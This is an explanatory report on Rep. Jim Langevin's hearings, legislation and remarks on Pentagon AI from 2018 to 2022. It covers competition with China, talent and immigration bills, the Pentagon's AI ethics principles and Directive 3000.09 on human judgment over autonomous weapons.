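# Jim Langevin's public statements on military AI, autonomy and responsible use

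## Who Jim Langevin is and where he spoke about military AI

James R. "Jim" Langevin, a Democrat, represented Rhode Island's second congressional district in the US House of Representatives from January 2001 to January 2023. He had previously served in the Rhode Island legislature and as the state's secretary of state. A gun accident left him quadriplegic at sixteen, and he became the first quadriplegic to serve in Congress. In the House he became known for his work on cybersecurity, which led to a leading role in overseeing the Pentagon's adoption of artificial intelligence (AI).

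Langevin's main public statements on military AI date from 2018 to 2022, when the Defense Department set up its first central AI office and a national commission studied the subject for Congress. Military AI included far more than weapons. Pentagon officials who testified to his subcommittee described software that predicts when a helicopter will need repair, picks out objects in drone video or detects an intruder on a military network.

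### The offices he held

Langevin made most of these statements as a leader of one subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. In 2018, when Republicans controlled the House, he was the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of what was then the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. He became chairman when Democrats took the majority in January 2019. According to *Langevin to Chair Armed Services Subcommittee that Oversees Cybersecurity*, a reprint of his press release on the local site Progressive Charlestown, he had been ranking member for eight years. The subcommittee's duties listed in the release included cyber forces, intelligence, special operations, counterterrorism, weapons of mass destruction, and "science and technology," which covered AI.

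In 2021 the House Armed Services Committee created a separate panel for cyber and technology, the Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems, with Langevin as its first chairman. He told Federal News Network that Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat who chaired the full committee, "felt we needed more scope and depth" on these issues. Langevin chose not to run again and chaired the subcommittee until he left Congress in January 2023. By that March, when the hearing printed in the committee's *Cyberspace Operations* (2023) took place, the subcommittee had another new name and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired it.

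Alongside the chairmanship, Langevin served on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a US cyber strategy. The commission reported in 2020. He was one of its four legislators, according to Lawfare's short biography, *Jim Langevin*. He also co-founded the Congressional Cybersecurity Caucus and wrote or co-wrote dozens of cybersecurity bills. His record on cyber is much longer than his record on AI, and he spoke of the two together more than once.

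### What a subcommittee chairman can and cannot do

A subcommittee chairman picks the subjects of its hearings, presides over them and usually asks the first questions, which officials have to answer in public and on the record. He also leads the drafting of the subcommittee's part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly US law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. At an April 2022 hearing, Langevin counted more than 220 pieces of legislation, across all the subcommittee's subjects, enacted through three NDAAs in his three years as chairman (House Armed Services Committee, *Operations in Cyberspace and Building Cyber Capabilities Across the Department of Defense*, 2023). On AI, he and Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, secured nearly a dozen amendments in the committee's version of the fiscal 2022 act, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure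 Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*.

Langevin could not direct the Pentagon. A chairman's proposed text binds nobody until both chambers pass it and it becomes law, and even then the department's officials carry it out. In April 2022 he said that direct orders in law are powerful but lose their effect with overuse, so Congress more often asks for reports, briefings, quarterly updates and implementation plans. He said Congress had tried these milder tools hundreds of times on cyber matters and had passed 55 provisions on the cyber and technical workforce since 2010, yet "sometimes we seem no closer than we were before."

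An exchange at the same hearing shows the limits of that power. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 is an executive branch policy that governs some of the government's cyber operations. A news report had claimed that officials were considering changing it. Langevin, who supported the memorandum as written, asked whether to expect significant changes. John Plumb, the Pentagon's incoming principal cyber adviser, said he did not want to "box anybody in." Langevin said he hoped any revision would not depart sharply from the existing text, and that the subcommittee would follow up.

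Presidents also resist laws Congress has enacted. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) named 18 sections of the fiscal 2019 law that required his administration to report or publish information, and reserved his authority to withhold some of it. A reporting requirement, one of the tools Langevin relied on most, could therefore produce less information than Congress had asked for.

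### The AI commission and the Pentagon's AI center

Langevin refers throughout his statements to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), both created in 2018.

The NSCAI began as a bill by Stefanik, who then chaired the subcommittee. She introduced it on March 20, 2018 as H.R. 5356, and the Congressional Record shows it was referred to five committees at once. ProPublica's *H.R.5356* (2018) lists eight cosponsors, three Democrats and five Republicans, and no major action after a referral to a research subcommittee that May. Congress instead created the commission through section 1051 of the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which Trump signed on August 13, 2018 at Fort Drum, in Stefanik's district. The American Institute of Physics called her the key lawmaker behind the provision. Langevin was an early backer of the commission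 but not its author. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019), the transcript of a December 2018 hearing, he credited Stefanik's leadership and said he was "proud to join her in that effort."

Section 1051 placed the NSCAI "in the executive branch" but let members of Congress appoint 12 of its 15 commissioners. Trump welcomed the commission but objected to this arrangement because, he argued, people appointed by legislators cannot sit in the executive branch. He wrote that his administration would treat the commission as an independent entity. The commission had no power to give orders, and its task, according to its *Final Report*, was "to make recommendations to the President and Congress."

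Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the NSCAI. He had also led the Defense Innovation Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside technology advisers, for four years. The vice chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. The commissioners published some recommendations every quarter instead of saving them all for the final report due in March 2021. The NSCAI explained in its first-quarter recommendations of 2020 that the year's authorization and budget timetable was a chance to influence work already under way. The quarterly recommendations gave Langevin and Stefanik text they could turn into NDAA amendments while the commission was still sitting.

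Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered the creation of the JAIC in June 2018 and put it under the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy. That month, at a roundtable with industry, Langevin complained of a "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI across the department. In December he recalled the complaint and said he was pleased with the progress since then, naming the new center as the most notable part of it.

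At that point the JAIC had nearly 30 people. Deasy said the center would run "national mission initiatives" itself, beginning with predictive maintenance and disaster relief, while the military services would lead "component" initiatives using its shared tools and libraries. Doubleday (2018), in *Pentagon's artificial intelligence center to coordinate military AI projects above $15 million*, reported that the JAIC would coordinate every military AI project expected to cost more than $15 million, to keep standards and practices common. In 2022 the Pentagon folded the JAIC into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, so Langevin's statements about the JAIC concern its first few years.

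### The hearings and the other statements

The first of the main hearings took place on January 9, 2018, with Stefanik presiding and Langevin as ranking member. Its transcript is the House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019). Three witnesses from Washington research institutes testified: Dean Cheng of the Heritage Foundation, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security and William Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Stefanik wanted their testimony to inform later hearings, including those on the Pentagon's science and technology budget. The hearing covered quantum computing and biotechnology as well as AI. In his opening statement, Langevin listed AI with hypersonic weapons, cyber tools and directed energy as fields where the United States had to stay ahead.

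On December 11, 2018, the subcommittee held a hearing on the Pentagon's own AI work. Deasy testified with Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering. The members wanted to know how the department was organizing itself after the fiscal 2019 NDAA. Section 238 of that law required the Secretary of Defense to write a strategic plan for developing AI and moving it into operational use. Langevin asked how the JAIC would fit with the military services and the department's cloud computing plans, and how Porter's and Deasy's offices would divide the work. The hearing ended after an hour, when members were called to vote on the House floor.

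Langevin was chairman by September 17, 2020, when four members of the NSCAI testified about their interim work. The House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021) contains testimony from Schmidt; Work; Mignon Clyburn, who had spent nine years on the Federal Communications Commission; and José-Marie Griffiths, a university president who led the NSCAI's work on workforce issues. Langevin told them that the House version of the fiscal 2021 NDAA already included 11 provisions based on their first-quarter recommendations, most of them about recruiting and training people.

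Schmidt, Work and Clyburn returned on March 12, 2021 to present the final report, this time with Gilman Louie, who had worked on protecting American advantages in AI and on cooperation with other countries. The hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), was held jointly with the national security subcommittee of the House oversight committee, under Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts. By then the count had risen to 13 provisions in the enacted NDAA. The report contained more than 100 recommendations, and Langevin said over 50 of them fell within the Armed Services Committee's purview. He met the witnesses as an ally at both hearings, because he had helped to create the commission and was already carrying its proposals into law.

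The April 5, 2022 hearing was about cyber operations and took place some weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. General Paul Nakasone, who led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, testified with Plumb on the state of the military's cyber forces. Langevin, who had announced his retirement, used part of his opening statement to look back over two decades of cyber policy. He did not mention AI in the statement. The direct question about using AI to defend the Pentagon's networks came from Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican.

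Langevin's remarks on AI outside hearings were brief. In his January 2019 press release on becoming chairman, he mentioned hybrid warfare and cyber intrusions but not AI. In the 2021 interview with Federal News Network, he called AI increasingly important and said he wanted to continue putting NSCAI and Solarium Commission recommendations into law. He spoke more about the number of cyber teams, the leadership of Cyber Command and the lawsuits delaying the Pentagon's cloud contract. In March 2021 the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade group, listed him as a speaker at its conference on AI and national security, but NDIA's *Rep Jim Langevin* contains only a biography and none of his remarks.

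### How far the statements show his own view

Opening statements are prepared texts that staff usually help write. Langevin's statements from September 2020 and March 2021 share a few sentences almost word for word, including one about great powers racing for talent. Both also trace early AI research to Pentagon funding, though in different words. This repetition is good evidence that he was willing to take these positions publicly, but weaker evidence of what mattered most to him, since a chairman also speaks for his subcommittee and thanks his guests. The sentences in which he reports his own judgment, like the one about the "disjointed" approach, are better evidence of that.

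Vote Smart's *Chairman Langevin's Opening Statement at CITI Hearing on Cyber Capabilities* (2022) reproduces the press release for the April 2022 hearing, which is his opening statement in written form. At the hearing, he began with an unscripted remark about votes having delayed the start. The release and the transcript amount to one statement, but where they differ, the transcript is the better guide to what he said.

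Langevin's questions are harder to use as evidence of his views. He took no position when he asked Deasy what role he saw for AI in electronic warfare. But when he asked what the department was doing to make sure it owned the data collected under its authorities, he assumed that it should, and he pressed the point after Deasy talked about data formats instead. That follow-up makes the question a statement of position. The interview is also uneven. Langevin said there that he was "not a fan" of giving Cyber Command and the National Security Agency separate heads, a plainer opinion than any he offered about AI.

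It also doesn't mean much if Langevin didn't ask about a topic at a hearing. Members get five minutes a round, and in December 2018 he used up his first round and told the witnesses he still had other questions.

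## Competition with China, talent and data

Langevin argued that China and other rivals were investing heavily in new technology, and that future battles would depend on connecting weapons and sensors and interpreting their data. He said the Pentagon therefore needed more technical staff, usable data and faster ways to buy software. He believed the United States could stay ahead because an open society attracts talented people from everywhere. He made these points separately, in hearings, press statements and a floor speech between January 2018 and July 2022.

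### Keeping ahead of China

In his opening statement of January 9, 2018, Langevin called the battlefield uses of AI and the other technologies he listed "absolute game changers," according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. He did not single out AI, and his first questions were about quantum computing and directed energy. He also cited a forecast by the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development that China could overtake the United States in total research spending by 2019.

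The witnesses largely shared his concern. Scharre ranked China second to the United States in AI. He said that since 2014 China had published more papers than the United States on deep learning, a branch of AI, though he cautioned that this did not mean the papers were better. He also thought China's model of "military-civil fusion" let its armed forces adopt commercial inventions more easily than the Pentagon could.

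Langevin asked for a strategy toward China that would build up American technology generally, and he warned against "closing ranks" and alienating scientists abroad. Carter similarly said the United States should resist Chinese efforts to acquire its technology but still welcome China's best researchers. The panel disagreed about how to protect technology. Scharre suggested a regularly updated government list of critical fields to guide reviews of foreign investment. Cheng objected that officials have every incentive to add fields to such a list and none to remove them, so the controls could stifle the industries they cover.

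At a hearing in December 2018, Stefanik asked whether the United States had fallen behind in AI. Porter said it was ahead but in danger of losing its lead, and she credited decades of federal research funding for the country's large pool of academic experts. The House Armed Services Committee transcript records Langevin's statement urging the Pentagon to strengthen its ties with universities and companies, make better use of federal laboratories and invest in advanced research. He asked how the department would fund the NSCAI but proposed no budget for AI. Porter defended the $2 billion, five-year AI program at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, as a reasonable level of investment.

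### Software, sensors and data

By 2021 Langevin was explaining more fully why AI would matter in combat. He said at the March 2021 hearing that the future battlespace would be "a complex web of software, networks, and data," according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. He also described software and data as often the "beating heart" of military platforms, meaning ships, aircraft and other large equipment.

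Later that year, in a press release on the website Vote Smart, Langevin said he had often remarked that "science fiction is becoming fact." He said future battles would depend less on any one weapon than on connecting systems, analyzing data from hundreds of sensors and helping commanders make better decisions.

At the March hearing, Work had given the example of machine learning on a sensor, which could sort through the data the sensor collects and pass on only the useful part. This would speed up operations and keep communications links from clogging. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, pointed out that such a shift in priorities could affect jobs in many members' districts, since the Pentagon had built its strategy around large platforms. Work replied that commanders would adopt AI faster once they had seen it work and trusted it, but he did not address the effect on jobs. Langevin's opening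 statement had not named any platform that the Pentagon should give up.

Langevin had been asking about data since 2018. That December he repeated the saying that "data is the new oil" and listed access, integrity and labeling as key issues for the Pentagon. Porter said that current systems needed enormous amounts of training data, which people had to prepare by hand, and that algorithms trained on internet images generally did worse on drone or satellite imagery. The Pentagon therefore could not assume that a commercial system would work for its purposes. At Langevin's request, Porter expanded on DARPA's search for methods that need less data. The agency had made 16 awards of about $1 million each for one idea, building some physics into machine learning, within 90 days of announcing it.

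When Langevin pressed Deasy on who would own the data, Deasy said the JAIC would work through the legal questions case by case and then turn the answers into policy. Langevin said he was glad the department was thinking about it. Deasy also confirmed to Ralph Abraham, a Louisiana Republican, that companies would own some of the algorithms in Project Maven, which uses AI to search drone video. Abraham then said he wanted the rules in place before anyone built the algorithms. Abraham had the better argument, because the Pentagon loses bargaining power once it depends on a company's product.

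Security classification was another obstacle. In September 2020, Work recalled that Maven's managers could not train their algorithms at first because all the video they needed was secret. He asked what would happen if the department declassified it, and the answer was that security would not suffer. He recommended giving the JAIC and the chief data officer authority to declassify data for AI training, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. He was answering Stefanik, who regarded access to data as a form of infrastructure.

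### Buying software and absorbing it

Deasy told the subcommittee in 2018 that Pentagon purchasing rules often required him to describe a finished system one to three years ahead. He wanted to plan for the next 90 to 120 days, try a product and replace it if it failed. Langevin returned to this problem in March 2021, when he asked Schmidt and Louie whether the department could field AI faster than the normal process allowed. He also asked whether it would help to use the separate software acquisition pathway that Congress had created in the fiscal 2020 NDAA and recent pilot projects that gave software its own budget category.

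Schmidt called the pathway helpful but not sufficient. He knew many software companies that wanted to work with the Pentagon but could not find a buyer there. Louie said the department still bought software as if it were hardware, in large upgrades, although software needs continual work. Both men thought the buyers' habits had to change as well as the rules.

At the September 2020 hearing, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who had worked at the Pentagon, told the commissioners that she did not dispute their recommendations. She was concerned that the Pentagon's structure and incentives worked against new technology, whoever was in charge, and that the military services could keep making their own decisions with only a notional sign-off at the top. She asked what structural change would "no kidding, no joke" fix this.

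Work proposed creating a steering group of senior defense and intelligence officials and having the JAIC report directly to the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary. Schmidt wanted Congress to judge the department by its speed and called 15-year weapons cycles "crazy." Both approaches relied on senior officials continuing to push for change. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, noted that the Secretary already had the authority to move the JAIC and had not done so.

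### The race for talent

Langevin focused his September 2020 opening statement on people, saying that "great power competition is also a race for talent." He said American universities had served as a talent acquisition program for the whole economy because federal money for open research attracted people. He conceded that academic openness can conflict with the Pentagon's need for secrecy, but he thought a free society still let the country innovate faster than its rivals.

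The commissioners agreed that people were the main shortage. Griffiths said organizations that fail to adopt AI almost always lack qualified engineers and senior leaders who understand the technology. In a written answer after the 2018 hearing, Deasy had already called the workforce and recruiting pipeline a "critical shortfall" and estimated that the department should build up several thousand people with AI skills. Schmidt said many people would serve for much less money but gave up when an offer took three months or the email system did not work.

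Langevin's claim that talent enters the country through universities has held up well. Neufeld (2026) testified to Congress in March 2026 that over 70 percent of the immigrant founders of top US AI startups first came to the country on student visas. However, founding a company is not the same as working on defense.

His broader claim about free societies is harder to defend. Carter had told the subcommittee in 2018 that Americans tend to treat freedom as both necessary and sufficient for innovation, and he doubted it was either. He cited the space race, in which the Russians innovated without it. In March 2021, Louie argued more narrowly that China had trouble attracting foreign talent and could not match the top 1 percent of American AI researchers, so it concentrated on applying their discoveries. Langevin replied, "Well said." But if Louie was right, open research also supplied China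 with the discoveries it applied.

### The Pathway Act

Langevin and Stefanik's main proposal for keeping foreign researchers in the United States was the National Security Innovation Pathway Act, introduced in June 2020. "Unfortunately, much of that talent leaves because there are few options to remain," Langevin said in the press release (Vote Smart, *Langevin, Stefanik Introduce Legislation to Retain Top Talent for National Security*, 2020). The release listed AI, quantum information science, biology, robotics and hypersonics among the fields the bill would cover.

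Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Innovation Pathway Act* (2020), a foreign researcher could qualify in any of three ways:

- by working for a US employer on national security innovation;
- by doing Pentagon-funded research at an American university;
- by having expertise in a critical technology that the Pentagon had identified in its defense strategy or its science and technology strategy.

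The Secretary of Defense would designate the fields, run a competition among the candidates, and recommend people for admission, confirming in writing that admitting each one was essential to a critical technology or otherwise served national security. The Secretary of Homeland Security would then make the final decision on whether to grant special immigrant status, a route to permanent residence outside the usual visa caps.

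The 2020 bill allowed 100 researchers in the first year, rising to 500 a year by fiscal 2025. But at the hearing that September, Langevin said the program would "start out with 10 individuals" and that he wanted to expand it rapidly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-31* (2022) kept the number at 10 a year through 2030 and raised it to 100 only in 2031. Neither text explains the lower figure, nor did Langevin at the hearing. The most likely explanation is that a small program was easier to pass. On the House floor in July 2022, Langevin stressed that the measure covered "only 10 individuals" and waived no background checks, according to Vote Smart's transcript.

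Langevin had raised the bill's purpose with Schmidt in 2020, saying that restricting foreign talent seemed to play into China's hands and asking how limits on Chinese students and workers affected national security. Schmidt said he had been surprised by how many Chinese graduate students had worked on the top U.S. papers. He said American research would suffer if the country excluded them, and that some would go on to found rival companies in China. He called the Pathway Act "exactly a good answer." Schmidt was not neutral, since he had endorsed the bill in the June press release. His argument also concerned far more people than the ten researchers a year the bill would admit. That number could help particular projects but would barely change where Chinese graduates end up.

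Many members of Congress worried more about theft. In May 2018, the House Armed Services Committee debated an amendment aimed at researchers in foreign talent programs, such as China's Thousand Talents (Defense One, 2018). Anthony Brown, a Maryland Democrat, asked whether working with a colleague in China or going on a cultural exchange to Iran would count under it. The committee approved the amendment by voice vote. That December, Jody Hice, a Georgia Republican, asked how the Pentagon would protect its AI work from Chinese spying, and Porter said Thousand Talents aimed to transfer American technology and know-how by legal and illicit means. In June 2020, MeriTalk reported on the Pathway Act together with a Senate bill that would have given the State Department information about the sensitive technologies foreign researchers could access.

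The two sides disagreed about which loss was greater. Schmidt told the subcommittee that algorithms are hard to withhold because competitors will discover them anyway, while some specialized hardware deserves close protection. On that view, the United States loses more than it protects by sending a trained researcher home. Porter's warning supports the opposite conclusion for people who carry unpublished know-how. The Pathway Act relied on vetting to distinguish the two groups, and Louie likewise recommended visas for foreign science doctorates only with "appropriate screening."

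A House Armed Services task force on the future of defense recommended the bill in 2020, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Langevin then attached its text to larger bills. The House added it to the fiscal 2022 NDAA by 225 votes to 187, as recorded in Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 121 to House Bill 4350* (2021), and passed it again as part of the America COMPETES Act, a broad bill on economic competition. Vicky Hartzler, a Missouri Republican, opposed the act and complained that Democrats had blocked her amendments to keep out known Chinese spies.

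Neither vote produced a law. Langevin told the House in July 2022 that the Secretary of Defense still had no way to encourage such immigration, although the director of the CIA had held a similar power since 1949. The House approved the text a third time, by 226 votes to 201, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 279 to House Bill 7900* (2022). The final defense act did not include it, and Langevin retired the following January.

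### The two AI packages

He had more success with provisions that didn't involve immigration. In September 2020 Griffiths listed several of the 11 NSCAI-based provisions in the House version of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, including AI training for human resources staff, a pilot program to judge technical applicants by their portfolios, part-time jobs in government laboratories for university faculty, and a change to the military's entrance test to measure computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps a computer can follow.

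The package had grown to 13 provisions by the time it became law, though that total does not show which House proposals survived unchanged. Work testified in March 2021 that the law had given the JAIC a new reporting structure, which he called a strong first step. By ordering this change, which the Secretary of Defense had declined to make, Congress partly answered Slotkin.

The law did not solve the talent problem. At the same hearing, Clyburn said the most important need was still military and civilian careers in software, data science and AI. Many of the experts the commission interviewed at the start had since left government because they could not keep working on AI. When Langevin asked which major recommendations Congress had yet to act on, Schmidt began with talent.

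Langevin and Stefanik's 11 amendments for fiscal 2022 passed the House Armed Services Committee by voice vote. One created a chief digital recruiting officer to help the Pentagon attract and keep technical staff. Another put the department's science and technology strategy on a four-year cycle, to give research time to produce results, and required it to inform the wider defense strategy and emphasize ethical use. A third called for a strategy on competition in the information environment. The press release covers only the committee's approval, and the amendments were not yet law because the Senate still had to agree to a final text.

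### The 2025 deadline and the forecast about China

The NSCAI's program was expensive. In March 2021, Schmidt asked for up to $40 billion a year in federal AI research, and Work wanted the Pentagon's share to reach $8 billion by 2025. Glenn Grothman, a Wisconsin Republican, called the report impressive but said Congress had a duty to weigh AI's benefits and drawbacks before authorizing "what is likely to be billions of dollars for decades." He worried about privacy and false matches, and he wanted AI to shrink the government. When he proposed targets for cutting jobs, Schmidt suggested a quota for technical skills among new hires instead. Langevin thanked Grothman for his opening remarks but did not debate them.

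The commissioners wanted the country to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Work said that for the military this meant having the foundation in place to use AI across the force. The Pentagon could meet that loose standard by building shared computing systems and training its staff, without putting much AI into the field. Some of the commission's remedies could not have met the date. Clyburn said its proposed Digital Service Academy, a university for future civil servants, would need up to seven years to graduate its first class, so even if it had been founded on the day of the hearing, it might have had no graduates until 2028. The commissioners therefore proposed quicker measures too, including a part-time civilian reserve and a search for skilled coders already in uniform. The Pentagon was still reorganizing its AI offices in 2022, when it absorbed the JAIC.

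Lynch quoted the report's warning that China had the means to surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. Stefanik went further, saying China would gain superiority unless the United States fixed its organization and investment by 2025. Schmidt estimated that the United States was slightly ahead overall but could lose its lead within a few years, and that China already did better in electronic commerce, financial transactions and surveillance. In late 2026, American companies still make the strongest publicly available AI models, with the best Chinese models some months behind. The American lead has lasted longer than Schmidt feared, but the decade in the commission's warning runs to 2031.

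## Ethics and human judgment in autonomous systems

Langevin wanted the Pentagon and other countries to use AI responsibly. He said much less about what this would mean for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. At the AI hearings of December 2018, September 2020 and March 2021, he did not call for a treaty or a ban on such weapons, or say that a person should have to approve each strike.

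### Langevin's remarks on ethics

According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Langevin mentioned ethics once at the December 2018 hearing, when he listed "ethical and safety considerations for military applications" among the NSCAI's tasks. He asked Deasy and Porter about data, computing power and electronic warfare, but not about human control of weapons.

Soon after becoming chairman in January 2019, Langevin told Inside Defense that he wanted the Pentagon to develop policies for using AI. The outlet summarized his view, and the policies he meant could have concerned data or purchasing as easily as weapons.

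By September 2020 the Defense Department had adopted ethics principles drafted by the Defense Innovation Board. Langevin credited the board with helping the Pentagon "begin the necessary discussion on ethics in AI," and he praised it again in March 2021. Schmidt, the board's former chairman, was a witness both times, so the praise was partly a courtesy. Langevin did not discuss what the principles require.

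Langevin made his broadest claim in March 2021, when he said the NSCAI's most important recommendations concerned ethical AI that respects human rights. This "is what sets our Nation apart," he said, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. He gave no example, but Grothman did a few minutes later, when he accused China of using AI to support genocide in Xinjiang and suppress freedom in Hong Kong.

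Later in that hearing Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked how people, rather than algorithms, would keep making defense decisions. Work cited Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, and said that under its law of war manual nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. He also wanted the United States to declare that it would never give a machine authority to order a preemptive nuclear strike, and to ask its rivals to agree. Louie added that commanders must answer for the weapons they deploy.

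Langevin then said that although Americans "may view things that way," less friendly countries might act very differently. "We can't let that happen," he said, and he called international engagement critical. This was the closest he came to a statement on human control of weapons. He accepted the witnesses' account of American policy but was concerned about other countries' policies. Khanna's time had run out, and Langevin moved on to the next member without saying what form the engagement should take.

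That September, his amendment on the Pentagon's science and technology strategy put "ethical use and responsible development of technologies front and center," according to his press release on Vote Smart. The strategy guides research across many fields. A clause in it could influence which projects the department funds, but it would not set rules for commanders on when a weapon may fire.

### The September 2020 exchange on safeguards

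Langevin asked his most direct questions about ethics in a second round at the end of the September 2020 hearing. Work had just said that the competition with China was about values as well as technology, and that the United States should pursue AI with other democracies. Langevin responded that rivals were developing AI too, perhaps without the safeguards the United States was putting in place. He asked how the country could protect itself and how it could press others to use AI responsibly.

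Schmidt answered first, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript. He named surveillance as the most obvious misuse and called it a political matter between states. He said that China already had the technology and that "I don't know how to stop that technically." His one suggestion was that when Americans invent something with dangerous uses, they should pause to consider whether to release it widely.

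Clyburn said values had to be "baked in." She wanted the United States and its allies to agree on norms and then spread them, and she saw the principles as the source of strength.

Langevin then asked whether the commissioners had done anything to put safeguards in place. Work replied that about 100 officials from 13 democratic countries had met online that week to discuss how their militaries could use AI ethically. The JAIC had hosted the meeting, which began a group called the AI Partnership for Defense. The commission had not yet discussed it, but Work was certain it would approve. He called the meeting a very positive first step, and Langevin agreed.

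Langevin ended by asking whether any international effort, including at the United Nations, was taking up a framework for ethical AI "with seriousness." Work pointed to the talks on autonomous weapons that a UN group of government experts was holding under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. He said the Defense and State Departments attended regularly and that the talks were the main place for the debate.

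Nobody had told Langevin how to put pressure on a rival. Schmidt doubted that technology could do it, and Clyburn and Work mainly described cooperation among countries that already agreed. Only the UN talks included Russia and China. Work confirmed that the United States attended them but did not say whether they were likely to produce anything, and Langevin did not ask.

### The five principles

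The Pentagon adopted its AI ethics principles in February 2020, four months after the Defense Innovation Board recommended them. They apply to all of the department's AI, including office software, and there are five:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain answerable for how the department develops and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
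- Traceable: the staff involved understand the technology and can audit its data sources, design and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

Witnesses and members at Langevin's hearings described how far the technology was from meeting some of these. In 2018 Porter said that current systems could not explain what they did, which made them hard to trust, and that DARPA had a program to develop more explainable ones. She also said that Berkeley researchers had made an AI system misread stop signs as 45-mile-an-hour speed limit signs by putting tape on them. A military system with the same weakness would fail the reliability test once an enemy discovered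 the weakness.

In September 2020, Anthony Brown raised the issue of bias in AI used for targeting. He cited a National Institute of Standards and Technology study as finding that facial recognition was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify African American and Asian faces than white ones. Schmidt agreed that the problem was real. Clyburn recalled an AI product that had not detected her face. Griffiths recommended testing algorithms against many scenarios and hiring a more diverse workforce. Langevin called it "a very important topic to raise" but did not ask about it himself.

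None of the five principles requires a person to approve an attack. They leave that question to the directive on weapons.

### Directive 3000.09 and the human in the loop

In his opening statement that September, Schmidt warned that AI could lead to autonomous warfare. He said Work would tell the members that nobody should want weapons that fire without human intervention, and that "our military has a rule of human in the loop for that reason." A human in the loop is a person who must approve each action before the system takes it. The Pentagon has no such rule for weapons in general, but neither Langevin nor Work corrected him.

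The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, a few weeks after Langevin left Congress. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself. An operator-supervised weapon does the same, but a person watches and can stop it.

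The department may build and field all three. Developers must test a weapon realistically and design it to carry out attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for instructions. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or staffed base against sudden or massed attack are exempt from that review if they do not target people.

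A warship's missile defenses show why the exemption exists. Many US Navy ships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a last line of defense. Suppose a missile flying just above the waves at 300 meters per second first appears on radar 27 kilometers away. It will hit the ship in 90 seconds. Once it is within two kilometers, roughly where such a gun becomes useful, the crew has less than seven seconds left. If six missiles arrive together, no one can study each one and approve each burst of fire.

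The crew therefore makes its decision earlier. The captain considers the threat and what friendly or civilian aircraft may be nearby, then decides whether to switch the gun to automatic. In that mode, the gun detects approaching objects and fires if their speed and course meet set criteria. A crew member can stop it. This arrangement can meet the directive's standard because people judged when, where and against what the gun would fire. But it does not put a human in the loop, so the Navy could not use the automatic mode if the military had the rule Schmidt described.

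Work's summary in March 2021 was closer to the text, though he added that decisions over human life "will always be a human making those decisions." That is accurate if switching on the weapon counts as the decision, but a listener could easily have thought he meant that someone approves every shot.

The ship is an easy case because its targets are missiles and the danger lasts seconds. A drone that searches for enemy vehicles over a town for several hours is a much harder case. The commander may have judged the area correctly at launch, but civilians could enter it before the drone attacks. The directive permits such a weapon if it passes review. Whether the human judgment was "appropriate" depends on how long and how widely the drone may search, and no fixed limit determines this for every weapon.

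### Whether restraint costs an advantage

Lynch argued in March 2021 that Russia and China "do not struggle with the moral restrictions faced by democratic governments" on autonomous weapons. His remark implied that these restrictions put the United States at a disadvantage, but he did not propose dropping them, and he asked for strong oversight of AI to protect Americans' civil liberties.

The size of the handicap depends on the restriction. The United States doesn't ban autonomous weapons for its own military, so the handicap it accepts comes largely from testing, review and legal responsibility. These take time but also make for better weapons, since an army gains little from a targeting system that an enemy can fool with tape. Testing is also one way to earn the trust that Work said commanders needed. He also argued that AI could make targeting more precise and so reduce civilian casualties,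 in which case the same weapon would serve both restraint and effectiveness.

Requiring human approval for every shot is different because it takes time during the fight itself, and against a salvo of missiles that delay could lead to the loss of the ship. Lynch's concern is well founded here, and the directive already allows for it by not requiring such approval.

Stefanik told the same hearing that the Pentagon "must be willing to take on risk" and that Congress should support it. She had just said that money was limited and that the military must consider the future of systems without AI, so she mainly meant the risk of backing new technology over old. She was not asking for weaker safeguards; the previous September she had called ethical principles, accountability and an appropriate level of human oversight critical to public trust.

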